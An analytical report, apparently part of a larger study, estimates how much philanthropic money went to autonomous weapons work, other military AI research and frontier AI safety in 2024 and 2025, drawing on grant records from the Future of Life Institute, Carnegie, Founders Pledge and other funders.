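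The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants* lists one grant that partly concerns autonomous weapons, $170,000 for a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters. The grant was for education about nuclear weapons, irresponsible uses of AI "such as autonomous weapons", and hopeful visions of the future. If the money were split equally among the three subjects, each would get about $57,000. However, the list covers only "some" of the year's institutional grants, so the institute may also have funded subjects that don't appear on it.

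The only relevant grant for 2024 is the one to the federation, whose four subjects include military autonomy and nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025) lists a grant of $350,000 but does not state its purpose. The recipient's name could fit a project on either military AI or ordinary peace education, so the grant belongs only in a high count.

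Staff lists are more useful. In 2022 and 2023, Anna Hehir was the institute's programme manager for autonomous weapons, one of 19 listed staff in the first year and 21 in the second. By 2024, when the list had 22 names, her title was Head of Military AI, and a colleague, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, had become AI and National Security Lead. Job titles don't identify people who spend part of their time on weapons, such as the policy director or the communications team. They also don't show how much of Chaudhry's job concerns armed forces, since the same title could cover chip exports or the security of AI companies.

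The annual reports describe more work than one post suggests. In 2023 the institute advised Costa Rica's government on a regional conference, which produced a common Latin American position in favour of a treaty. In 2024 it took part in a West African conference in Sierra Leone and a conference in Vienna attended by 144 states, and it wrote a guide to autonomous weapons for diplomats. The 2024 report lists all of this under "Military AI Work", but every activity in that section concerns autonomous weapons, so classifying the work by its heading would put it in the wrong area.

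The clearest example of the institute's work on other military AI is *Artificial Escalation*, a 2023 short film. In the film, the American, Chinese and Taiwanese militaries have built AI into their nuclear command systems, and their commanders cannot keep up with events. The institute has not published the film's cost. Its research grants on the effects of nuclear war fall outside all three areas because they concern fires, crops and the ozone layer, not AI.

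### A low and a high count

The low count for autonomous weapons assumes one full-time post and no other spending. Payroll in 2024 was $3.56 million, or about $162,000 for each of the 22 listed staff. That average probably understates the cost of a post, since it excludes travel, lawyers, publicity and office expenses. If each person accounts for an equal share of all spending except grants, one post costs $461,000.

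The high count uses the annual report's description of policy work, which had four headings in 2024: civilian AI governance, company safety practices, military AI and deepfakes. If each received a quarter of the $5.32 million policy budget, autonomous weapons received $1.33 million. That share seems high given the staff list, but the weapons team may have spent heavily on outside help. A quarter of the $750,000 that the federation had received adds $0.19 million.

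For other military AI, the low count is zero because no post or grant in 2024 clearly belongs there. The high count includes Chaudhry's post at its full cost and another quarter of the federation's money.

The 2025 figures are less certain because they are based on the 2024 staff list and policy headings. They assume that military work grew by 41 percent, as payroll did. Total spending on the institute's own programmes doubled, but much of the increase was marketing. The recent projects featured on its website include a declaration on "pro-human" AI and an index of company safety, but none are about weapons. The 2025 high counts also assume that the federation received the second half of its grant that year.

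| Part of the estimate | Autonomous weapons, low | Autonomous weapons, high | Other military AI, low | Other military AI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: the institute's own work | $0.16M | $1.33M | $0 | $0.46M |
| 2024: Federation of American Scientists | $0 | $0.19M | $0 | $0.19M |
| **2024 total** | **$0.16M** | **$1.52M** | **$0** | **$0.65M** |
| 2025: the institute's own work | $0.23M | $1.87M | $0 | $0.65M |
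| 2025: Federation of American Scientists | $0 | $0.19M | $0 | $0.19M |
| 2025: Peace Research and Education Program | $0 | $0.35M | $0 | $0.35M |
| **2025 total** | **$0.23M** | **$2.41M** | **$0** | **$1.19M** |

The two high counts for 2025 cannot both be right, because each includes the whole $350,000 peace grant. Any total that already counts the federation's grant under security institutes must also exclude the federation's lines.

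Autonomous weapons took between 1 and 9 percent of the institute's spending in 2024, and Roff's 1.4 percent share of Musk's gift falls within that range. The uncertainty matters more for the total spent on autonomous weapons work than for the institute's own budget, because Stop Killer Robots spends about $1.4 million a year. In 2025 the institute may have spent anywhere from a sixth of that amount to considerably more than it on the subject. A reasonable middle estimate is the full cost of one staff post, about $0.46 million in 2024 and $0.65 million in 2025, which allows for the conferences and publications without assuming that weapons work received as much as the institute's campaigns for AI laws.

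## Military AI inside nuclear and peace grants: Carnegie and Founders Pledge

Some foundations that have funded nuclear arms control for decades now support research on AI because AI could make nuclear war more likely. They list these grants under nuclear security or peace, which makes them easier to miss than grants from the Future of Life Institute, which is well known for its work on AI.

The largest of these funders is the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that Andrew Carnegie established in 1911. (The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which has received several of its grants, is a separate think tank.) In October 2025, the Corporation's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) reported more than 600 nuclear security grants over four decades, totaling more than $160 million, not adjusted for inflation. Less than four months later, its *$8.2 Million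 in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) reported over 620 grants totaling about $180 million since 1983. The 20 grants in the later announcement account for less than half of the dollar increase, so much of the rest is probably rounding. Both totals average about $4 million a year.

### Why AI research appears under nuclear security

AI can affect nuclear risk even if humans keep control of the weapons. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, AI is becoming part of early warning, decision support and intelligence analysis in systems connected to nuclear weapons. A false alarm from such a system could lead a government to think it was under attack, with only minutes to decide what to do.

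Carnegie has treated AI as one of several technologies that could upset the nuclear balance, along with cyberattacks, hypersonic missiles and weapons in space. Philanthropy New York's *Carnegie Corporation Seeking Research on Emerging Technology Threats to Nuclear Stability* (2016) quotes a call for proposals in which Carnegie expected a new arms race to be "especially hard to contain" because technologies such as automation also have civilian uses and governments only partly control them.

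One of the resulting grants gave the Australian National University $450,000 to study how better sensors, data processing and AI are changing anti-submarine warfare. Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, so that they can retaliate even after a surprise attack. A government that feared losing its submarines might be quicker to use their missiles in a crisis. Although the project was about AI in conventional naval warfare, Carnegie funded it because of the risk of nuclear war.

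The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms and conflict, has received two grants of this kind. The first, $400,000 in September 2017, paid for a 30-month project on machine learning and autonomy. SIPRI planned to examine how much these capabilities featured in the modernisation plans of all nine nuclear-armed states. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)* describes the second, a two-year grant from September 2024. It funds work on how AI in conventional forces might create unintended pressure to use nuclear weapons, which should produce a set of options for reducing that risk.

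All three grants count as other military AI if a researcher classifies them by output, but not if the researcher follows the funder's label.

### Carnegie's AI grants by year

Carnegie has announced three rounds of grants specifically on new technology and nuclear risk. The first gave $3 million to six projects (Ford, 2015, *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants*). None of the project titles mentions AI, though two refer to "disruptive technologies". The maximum grant was $500,000, so all six projects must have received about that much.

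The second round, eight grants totaling $3.13 million, appears to date from 2017, although Carnegie's website dates the announcement, Ford's *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security* (2019), to December 2019. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Carnegie Endowment Wins Grant for Work to Reduce Cyber Threats* (2017) reported one of the eight grants in October 2017, and Carnegie's database dates SIPRI's grant to that September.

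The third round, in October 2025, gave $3.21 million to seven organisations. The only grant description that mentions AI is for $500,000 to the Arms Control Association, which will work with its partners to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. One partner, the European Leadership Network, promises "a comprehensive menu of specific options" on its *Firebreaks* page.

Carnegie gave a further $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology to train 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year in AI, partly through courses in Silicon Valley. Carnegie announced the grant in January 2026, but Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* dates it to 11 December 2025, so it counts as a 2025 commitment.

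The table covers these rounds, the January 2026 announcement, and Carnegie's records for SIPRI and the Institute for Security and Technology. Carnegie's database could contain other grants that belong in the table. The last column lists technology grants that might include AI.

| Year | Grants that name AI or machine learning | Total | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None | $0 | Two grants, about $1.0M |
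| 2017 | Australian National University, $450,000; SIPRI, $400,000 | $850,000 | Two grants, $652,000 |
| 2021 | None | $0 | One grant, amount not included |
| 2024 | SIPRI | Amount not included | None |
| 2025 | Arms Control Association, $500,000; Institute for Security and Technology, $400,000 | $900,000 | Four grants, $2.0M |

The amounts in the third column add up to $1.75 million. If SIPRI's 2024 grant was the same size as its first, the total is $2.15 million, or just over 1 percent of the $180 million that Carnegie has given for nuclear security. The possible additions with known amounts would raise the total to about $5.8 million.

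### What a keyword search gets wrong

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Grants Database* has 7,769 records, on subjects ranging from public libraries to nuclear weapons. The descriptions from the rounds above show how well a search for "artificial intelligence" would find the relevant grants.

Six grant descriptions contain the search term, and four of those grants are about military AI. One of the other two supports AI teaching and research at African universities. The other gives $450,000 to Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding charity, for a computer simulation of how conflicts escalate. The simulation uses AI, but the project doesn't study AI in armed forces.

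The same search misses SIPRI's 2017 grant, whose description refers to "machine learning" and "autonomy". It also misses all nine possible additions. The descriptions of the four from 2025 use the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies". One of those four is a $500,000 grant to the Rhode Island School of Design to study nuclear decision-making in a crisis. The 2021 grant paid for research on new trends in nuclear command and control, and its description never mentions AI.

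The search therefore finds four of the five clear grants, or 80 percent. If all nine possible additions belong in the count, it finds four of 14, or 29 percent. It would find seven more grants if it included "machine learning" and "disruptive technologies", but someone would still have to read each project's publications to see how much of the work concerned AI.

Funding for AI work is harder to find when it comes through general grants. In January 2026 Carnegie gave Princeton University $800,000 for scientific research and training on nuclear arms control. Some of the researchers may well study AI, but the grant description doesn't mention it.

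Press releases would be a worse place to search. The introduction to the January 2026 announcement mentions research on how AI and space are shaping nuclear risks, but only two of the 20 grants listed below it, the training programme and the simulation, mention AI. Someone who searched announcements and recorded the headline amount would enter $8.2 million when the correct figure is about $400,000.

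Searching by recipient creates a different problem, because research institutes also receive government money. SIPRI (2025), for example, published a report on international policy for autonomous weapons with funding from the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries.

### The consortium and Longview's nuclear fund

Carnegie now makes some of its nuclear grants with other donors. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that Carnegie had launched a consortium with Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens (not the Dutch peace organisation PAX). The members committed $10.2 million over two years and named AI and space among their particular interests.

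AI hardly appears in the projects the consortium chose. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects worth $5.44 million, selected from nearly 500 applications. None has AI in its title. The project most likely to involve AI is a $385,000 one at the University of Pennsylvania on confidence-building measures, competition between the United States and China, and risks from emerging technologies. Even if all of it concerned AI, it would be only 7 percent of the round's funding.

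The awards also appear in more than one list. Carnegie provided $2.99 million of the $5.44 million and included its share in the $8.2 million it announced the same day. The two announcements therefore cover $10.7 million in grants, though adding them gives $13.7 million. The conflict mediation group Inter Mediate received one grant of $440,000, which appears in full in the consortium's list and is split between Carnegie's list ($400,000) and Founders Pledge's ($40,000). Adding all three entries would give $880,000.

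Longview Philanthropy also runs its own nuclear fund. According to its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page, the fund supports research on how military technologies such as AI-enabled targeting affect deterrence and escalation, "with particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection". The page does not divide the fund's giving by topic. Carl Robichaud, who co-manages the fund, previously led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking and oversaw the 2015 and 2017 rounds, which may partly explain why the two funders approach AI so similarly.

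*New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* says the programme began with plans for up to $10 million. By December 2022, the amount depended on finding new donors. The programme's first commitment was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. The planned $10 million would therefore be a poor measure of what the programme gave, and an even worse measure of what it gave for work on military AI.

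These funders have been working in a field that lost its largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* reports that nuclear issues receive about 0.005 percent of all philanthropy, and that the donor's decision to leave in 2020 cut the field's funding in half. Research on AI and nuclear weapons may therefore have had to compete with older nuclear work for less money, even as donors gave much more to AI safety.

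### The Peace and Security Funding Index

The Peace and Security Funding Index collects grants from many foundations and sorts them by issue. It is the closest thing to a public record of the whole field, but it has no category for autonomous weapons or military AI.

The first edition of the *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016), by Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group, counted $283.2 million in 1,999 grants from 288 foundations in 2013. Its "Military Technologies" category had five grants worth $0.3 million, about 0.1 percent of the total, while nuclear issues received $29.8 million. The published table doesn't show which technologies those five grants covered.

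The small figure for military technologies may be too low. Most of the grants were classified under one of five "Other" categories, often because their descriptions were too vague. A general support grant to an institute that studied drones could easily have ended up there.

Later editions have larger totals. Candid's *Peace and Security Funding Index* gives $357 million for 2014, and the 2019 edition, by Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, gives $435.4 million in 2,162 grants for 2017. The 2019 edition's 24 issue areas no longer include military technologies. A 2020 edition followed.

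| Issue area, 2017 | Amount | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear issues | $48.1M | 203 |
| Weapons | $44.9M | 52 |
| National security, foreign policy and diplomacy | $27M | 171 |
| Cybersecurity | $7.8M | 31 |
| Militarism | $1.2M | 8 |

Grants on military AI could fall in any of these areas. Carnegie's two 2017 grants most likely belong under nuclear issues, where they would make up 1.8 percent of the money. The treaty campaign seems to fit under "Weapons," but the Oak Foundation's $25,000 gift that year was less than a thousandth of that category's total, so almost all of the money must have gone to other work.

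The index assigns a grant's full value to every category it fits, so adding the rows counts some grants more than once. Its three main groups of issues add up to $548.5 million, 26 percent more than the actual total. But the index leaves out grants between the foundations it covers, which avoids one form of double counting.

The index also has an online map with more recent data, but the map's figures differ from those in the published editions. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* cites the map for $72.9 million in nuclear funding in 2017, about 50% more than the index reports. The map may have added grants that were reported late. It may also include public money, since Maryland Philanthropy Network's *Peace and Security Funding Index* says the map's data cover the US government. The forecasting question's figures fall from $83.7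 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. Late reporting could exaggerate that drop, though MacArthur's departure makes a real decline likely.

### The 2022 Founders Pledge report

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs decide where to give, published one of the few studies written specifically for donors interested in military AI. Ruhl (2022) presented the study, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, on the EA Forum in May 2022.

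Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* argues in its executive summary that the greatest danger is strategic. Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems could speed up a crisis and leave leaders little time to think. Officers may trust a computer's advice too readily, an error known as automation bias. Complex systems may have accidents that an enemy mistakes for an attack. Competition over military AI may also make governments less careful about the safety of more advanced AI. Any of these could contribute to a war between great powers, including a nuclear one.

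Ruhl finds the subject neglected, partly because the largest organisations working on it focus on humanitarian issues. The few people who study automation bias or strategic stability receive less money, and the field has too few experts. The summary gives no dollar amounts for either group, so its comparison needs checking against other records.

Stop Killer Robots' accounts support Ruhl's comparison if CSET is left out. The campaign spent an estimated $1.1 million to $1.5 million in the year to March 2022. On the strategic side, Carnegie's two clear grants from 2017 were worth $850,000 over several years, and the CNAS working group's $101,187 covered 18 months. But CSET's military research, much of which helps armed forces use AI, cost about $1.7 million to $2.9 million a year, more than the campaign spent. The comparison is therefore plausible for organisations that specialise in these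 risks, but weaker for military AI research as a whole.

The report's two principles for choosing what to fund are to focus on strategic risks, including effects on nuclear stability, and on the countries most likely to build the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two governments. It therefore prefers research and confidence-building measures to a legally binding ban. It argues that these measures have worked before with technologies that armed forces considered useful, while a ban is harder to achieve.

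### How a treaty supporter would answer

Supporters of a treaty could reject the division between humanitarian and strategic work, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute does in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He argues that some autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker could use them in very large numbers, and that they could make wars, including nuclear wars, more likely to start or escalate. A rule requiring human control might reduce these risks as well as protect civilians. Aguirre also thinks negotiating over these weapons would give governments experience they will need to manage more powerful AI.

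The strategic argument has been part of the campaign for years. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) cites a letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a "military AI arms race". Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich, belongs to a committee that co-founded the treaty campaign. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he accepts that a treaty is difficult because it requires new diplomatic language and armed forces do not want to give up the advantages of autonomy. He still considers binding regulation essential.

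Many countries support action on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots notes that 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024. According to the OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026), 128 countries reached consensus on a framework in September 2026. But human rights groups complained that the text weakened civilian protections, and Russia and the United States blocked treaty negotiations two months later. These events fit Ruhl's prediction that a binding ban would be hard to achieve.

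His alternative has run into trouble too. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes REAIM, a series of government summits that produce non-binding commitments on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the agreement from the 2024 Seoul summit, but China did not. Only 35 of 85 participants signed the next one. A treaty supporter could fairly ask why donors should expect much from voluntary measures when governments are refusing those as well.

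The best reply is that Ruhl recommended starting with the most important countries rather than large summits. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This voluntary commitment between two great powers came sooner than any treaty on autonomous weapons, but it is much narrower because it does not cover drones that choose their own targets.

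### The fund and its US–China dialogues

Founders Pledge set up a fund that drew on this research. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists war between great powers and threats to nuclear stability among the fund's subjects. Much of the fund's money goes to "Track II" dialogues, unofficial talks between experts and former officials that keep rival countries in contact when their governments are barely speaking.

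The table shows the main US–China grants, some of which also involve other countries. It draws on Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, *Reducing global risks* and *2025 Impact Report*. Outside donors paid for the 2023 grant on the fund managers' advice, and the fund shared the cost of the Carnegie Endowment grant with a group of donors.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Main subject |
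|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Forum | 2023 | $200,000 | Nuclear strategy |
| US National Academy of Sciences | 2024 | $429,000 | Coordinating dialogues among great powers |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2024 | $300,000 | Competition in advanced AI |
| INHR | 2025 | $200,000 | Advanced AI, and AI in biology |
| Pacific Forum | 2025 | $250,000 | Nuclear strategy, with Russia |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 2025 | $140,000 | Superintelligence |
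| Brookings and Hoover institutions | 2025 | $50,000 | Advanced AI and national security |
| Inter Mediate | 2025 | $40,000 | Nuclear crises |

These grants total $1.61 million, but none is clearly for other military AI. Four of them, worth $690,000, mainly concern advanced AI and fit better under frontier AI safety. The rest are about nuclear weapons or diplomacy in general.

According to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, INHR's work included teaching policymakers about the risks of AI in biology at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. Because REAIM is a military AI summit, a researcher could reasonably but mistakenly classify this work as military AI.

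The fund's clearest military AI grant came in October 2026, when it gave $100,000 for talks on AI and nuclear risk run by the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five frontier AI grants totaling $1.16 million, including $200,000 from Founders Pledge's wider community. Although the fund grew partly out of research on military AI, it has recently given far more to frontier AI safety.

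The fund's reported totals appear inconsistent. *Reducing global risks* reports $2.1 million granted to 12 projects. The 2025 report gives $3.57 million for all years and $1.68 million for 2025, which leaves $1.90 million for all earlier years. The $2.1 million may include gifts that members made alongside the fund.

Small grants can matter a lot in this field. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that unofficial dialogues involving the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year from all philanthropists. In 2025 the fund spent $930,000 on such dialogues, which would be 23 to 93 percent of that total. This included $250,000 for a dialogue with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The program's page also lists confidence-building measures for military AI among the work the program funds, but gives no amount for them.

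### What Founders Pledge thinks now

Four years later, Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's head of research, looked back at the report in *What happens when war gets automated?*. The report had cited a forecast of the chance that an autonomous weapon would carry out an assassination by 2025. That did not happen, but Lerner thinks it was close, given how common autonomous drones have become in Ukraine. The report also cited Aguirre's estimate that AI could reduce the cost of killing a person in war to less than $400. Lerner puts the cost for Ukrainian drones at about $1,000, which he calls "almost there", though it is more than twice the estimate.

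He is more confident in the warning that AI would make wars dangerously fast. As evidence, he cites Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza, and suggests that reliance on AI may already have made American operations in Iran dangerously fast. These examples are relevant to decision-support systems, which the treaty campaign did not cover until 2025.

Lerner also credits years of unofficial diplomacy for the agreement between Biden and Xi, and says the fund supported US–China AI dialogues that preceded it. The timing fits that account, but it does not show that the dialogues caused the agreement or that the agreement depended on this fund's money. Both governments had their own reasons to want human control over nuclear weapons.

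The reassessment still mainly recommends funding dialogues and research on controlling escalation. It does not revisit the comparison between humanitarian and strategic funding or the argument against a ban.

### How much to count for 2025

The low count includes only grants whose descriptions clearly concern military AI. The high count adds Carnegie's four grants on disruptive technologies, the University of Pennsylvania project, and three grants from Founders Pledge. The Founders Pledge grants are $400,000 for research on ending a nuclear war, which also covers the effects of AI agents; $100,000 for teaching arms control experts about AI; and the $50,000 Brookings and Hoover grant.

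| Funder | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | $0.90M | $2.90M |
| Other consortium members | $0 | $0.39M |
| Founders Pledge fund | $0 | $0.55M |
| Total | $0.90M | $3.84M |

The table counts the awards announced in January 2026 as 2025 commitments and leaves out Longview's separate nuclear grants. It also excludes the Future of Life Institute's grant to the Federation of American Scientists, which a search of nuclear funders would miss.

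Carnegie's technology grants usually last about two years, so the low count represents roughly $0.45 million of work a year, about a third of what Stop Killer Robots spends. Carnegie's four grants on disruptive technologies make up more than half of the high count. Reading those projects' proposals or publications would narrow the range more than searching for additional small grants.

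## The combined estimate and how far it can be trusted

In 2025, donors gave about $526 million to frontier AI safety, $2.9 million to work on autonomous weapons and $3.5 million to work on other military AI. The frontier AI safety figure is probably right to within about 30 percent, but the other two could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table shows all three amounts in millions of US dollars.

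| Area | 2024 low | 2024 best | 2024 high | 2025 low | 2025 best | 2025 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Other military AI | 0.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Frontier AI safety | 128 | 246 | 293 | 376 | 526 | 636 |

By the best estimates, frontier AI safety received 97.8 percent of the money in 2024 and 98.8 percent in 2025. The share for autonomous weapons fell from 1.1 to 0.5 percent.

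The available records are not enough to make an estimate for a third, earlier year. For 2019, the only total for frontier AI safety is 80,000 Hours' estimate of about $40 million from effective altruists, which is less than the $55 million that CSET alone received that January. The published records are also not detailed enough to separate the Future of Life Institute's weapons work from its other work that year.

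### Building the frontier AI safety figures

| Part, in $ millions | 2024 low | 2024 best | 2024 high | 2025 low | 2025 best | 2025 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 107 | 168 | 196 | 260 | 351 | 409 |
| Other funders | 16 | 62 | 80 | 112 | 149 | 181 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 16 | 17 | 4 | 26 | 46 |
| Total | 128 | 246 | 293 | 376 | 526 | 636 |

The best estimates use Coefficient Giving's own figures for its commitments. Many of its grants pay for several years of work, but it does not publish their lengths. The low estimates therefore assume that every grant lasts two years, and count half the money in the year it was committed and half in the next. The low estimate for 2024 also needs the amount committed in 2023, which McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts at about $46 million. The high estimate for 2025 uses the bulletin's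 $409 million, and the high estimate for 2024 raises $168 million by the same 17 percent.

The best estimates for frontier AI safety measure money promised, while most of the military figures measure work paid for. If Coefficient Giving's grants last two years on average, the best estimate of the 2025 total falls from $526 million to $435 million.

The best estimate for the other funders in 2025 uses the figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, minus the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to other causes and the $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund. The low estimate also excludes Macroscopic, whose $30 million may include grants to other causes, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which passes on other funders' money. It also includes $10 million for AISTOF instead of $15 million. The high estimate adds $30 million for Astralis.

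The 2024 figures need more guesswork. The best estimate includes just under $30 million from Longview and $27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also reduces the Long-Term Future Fund's $4 million by 40 percent, the share of that fund's money that came from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The low estimate leaves out Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, and uses McAleese's smaller figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The high estimate assumes that 89 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving went to AI, as it may have in 2025, and includes as much as $7 million from AISTOF.

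The bulletin has no row for the Future of Life Institute, even though the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. Its income from the related Lightcone Foundation is money donated in earlier years, so the estimate counts only the institute's spending. None of that spending has to be subtracted as public money, because the institute accepts no government funding. Grants promised but not yet paid also make little difference, since the institute owed $43,000 in such grants at the end of 2025.

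It is less clear what the grants paid for. The accounts record $26.7 million in grants for 2025, but the public list includes only eight, worth $7.1 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes these as "some of the institutional grants" and says many others were made through calls for proposals. The high count includes nearly all the institute's spending. The best estimate includes the institute's own work and the listed grants, minus about $1 million for military subjects. The low count includes only the two largest listed grants, to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

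Starting from funders also avoids counting money again when a recipient announces it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET among the laboratory's supporters. Adding the $30 million to the table would count most of it twice. CSET's part could come from grants Open Philanthropy made years earlier.

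### Building the two military figures

| Autonomous weapons, in $ millions | 2024 low | 2024 best | 2024 high | 2025 low | 2025 best | 2025 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 0.96 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Its members' own spending | 0 | 0.69 | 1.46 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.46 |
| Future of Life Institute's own work | 0.16 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 1.87 |
| The institute's mixed grants | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
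| Total | 1.51 | 2.69 | 4.85 | 1.19 | 2.90 | 5.54 |

| Other military AI, in $ millions | 2024 low | 2024 best | 2024 high | 2025 low | 2025 best | 2025 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and peace funders | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.39 |
| CSET | 0 | 2.28 | 3.19 | 0 | 2.28 | 2.91 |
| Future of Life Institute's own work | 0 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| The institute's mixed grants | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
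| Stop Killer Robots' newer subjects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Total | 0.20 | 2.90 | 4.04 | 0.65 | 3.45 | 6.82 |

The second decimal place is there only so that readers can check the sums.

Currency affects only the campaign's figures. An exchange rate 5 percent above or below the $1.25 to the franc used here would change its Swiss spending of $0.60 million by $30,000. A larger uncertainty is that Mines Action Canada's figures, treated here as Canadian dollars, may be in US dollars, the currency Stop Killer Robots uses in its own accounts for the year to March 2025. If so, the campaign spent $1.87 million in 2024 instead of $1.35 million, and about $1.67 million in 2025. The high counts use those figures.

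The best estimate counts half of each Carnegie grant in the year of the award and half in the next. For 2025, it includes half of the $900,000 that Carnegie awarded that year for clearly military AI projects, plus half of SIPRI's 2024 grant, assuming that grant was worth $400,000 like the first one. It excludes the CNAS working group because the group's 18-month funding ended well before 2024. The group received the money in September 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* (2021).

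CSET's grants from Open Philanthropy add nothing to 2024 or 2025 if they are counted when promised, but $14.6 million to each year if they are spread over their full length. The best estimate assigns 15.5 percent of that to other military AI, the midpoint of the 11 to 20 percent range suggested by CSET's output. The 2024 high count also includes Hewlett's $275,000. Some of CSET's work belongs under frontier AI safety, but counting it there would add less than 2 percent to that area's total in either year.

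The campaign's small grants to members are counted only once, as campaign spending, so the estimate for members covers only work they funded themselves. That estimate ranges from $0.33 million to $1.46 million. The best estimate, $0.69 million, is the geometric mean of the two, which suits this range better than a simple average because the top is more than four times the bottom.

The estimate divides dual-purpose money by the output rule where a project has named subjects. It therefore counts a quarter of the Future of Life Institute's $750,000-a-year grant to the Federation of American Scientists toward each military area. Both high counts for 2025 include the institute's $350,000 peace grant and the fifth of the campaign's money that may have paid for work on AI targeting, so adding them requires subtracting about $0.7 million that would otherwise be counted twice.

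The tables leave out one large uncertainty, which is how much Longview gave for research on AI and nuclear risk. According to the bulletin's notes, Longview gave more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and more than $75 million across all causes. The difference, about $15 million, covers nuclear weapons and everything else Longview supports. If a tenth of it went to research on AI and nuclear risk, the best estimate for other military AI would rise by more than 40 percent.

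### What the general foundations give

Ten large foundations with no special interest in AI safety or disarmament, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, recently formed Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million on AI over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. The examples under security are driverless cars and automated lending decisions. The announcement mentions risks to national security only in passing, as one of the public's worries.

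The coalition's first 12 recipients shared $8 million. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, their work includes journalism, workers' rights and community oversight of AI. None of the grant descriptions mentions weapons or armed forces. One grant is still relevant. It provides $500,000 for LEAD AI, an initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

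The Packard Foundation's *Council on Foreign Relations* (2026) describes LEAD AI differently. Packard gave it $150,000 to bring leaders together on AI and security, specifically the "ethics of AI used in war and surveillance". A search for military terms would find Packard's grant but miss the coalition's, which is more than three times as large. If half of both grants went to discussions of war, the 2026 estimate for other military AI would rise by $325,000. Neither grant affects the totals for 2024 or 2025. Packard also belongs to the coalition, so counting both its payments into the shared fund and the grants the fund makes would count the same money twice.

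Among the funders in the bulletin, only Coefficient Giving gave more to AI safety in 2025 than the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gives to AI projects each year, but McGovern mainly funds useful applications. The foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) announces $73.5 million for 144 organisations. More than 100 of the grants are for $600,000 or less, and none of those is for work on weapons or military AI. The Institute for Security and Technology received $400,000 to assess risks from large language models, which fits frontier AI safety better than military AI. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory does defence research, but McGovern's $250,000 for its Beaver Works programme was for student outreach. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports another $75 million in 149 grants the next year, for projects such as farming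 advice and medical supplies for disasters.

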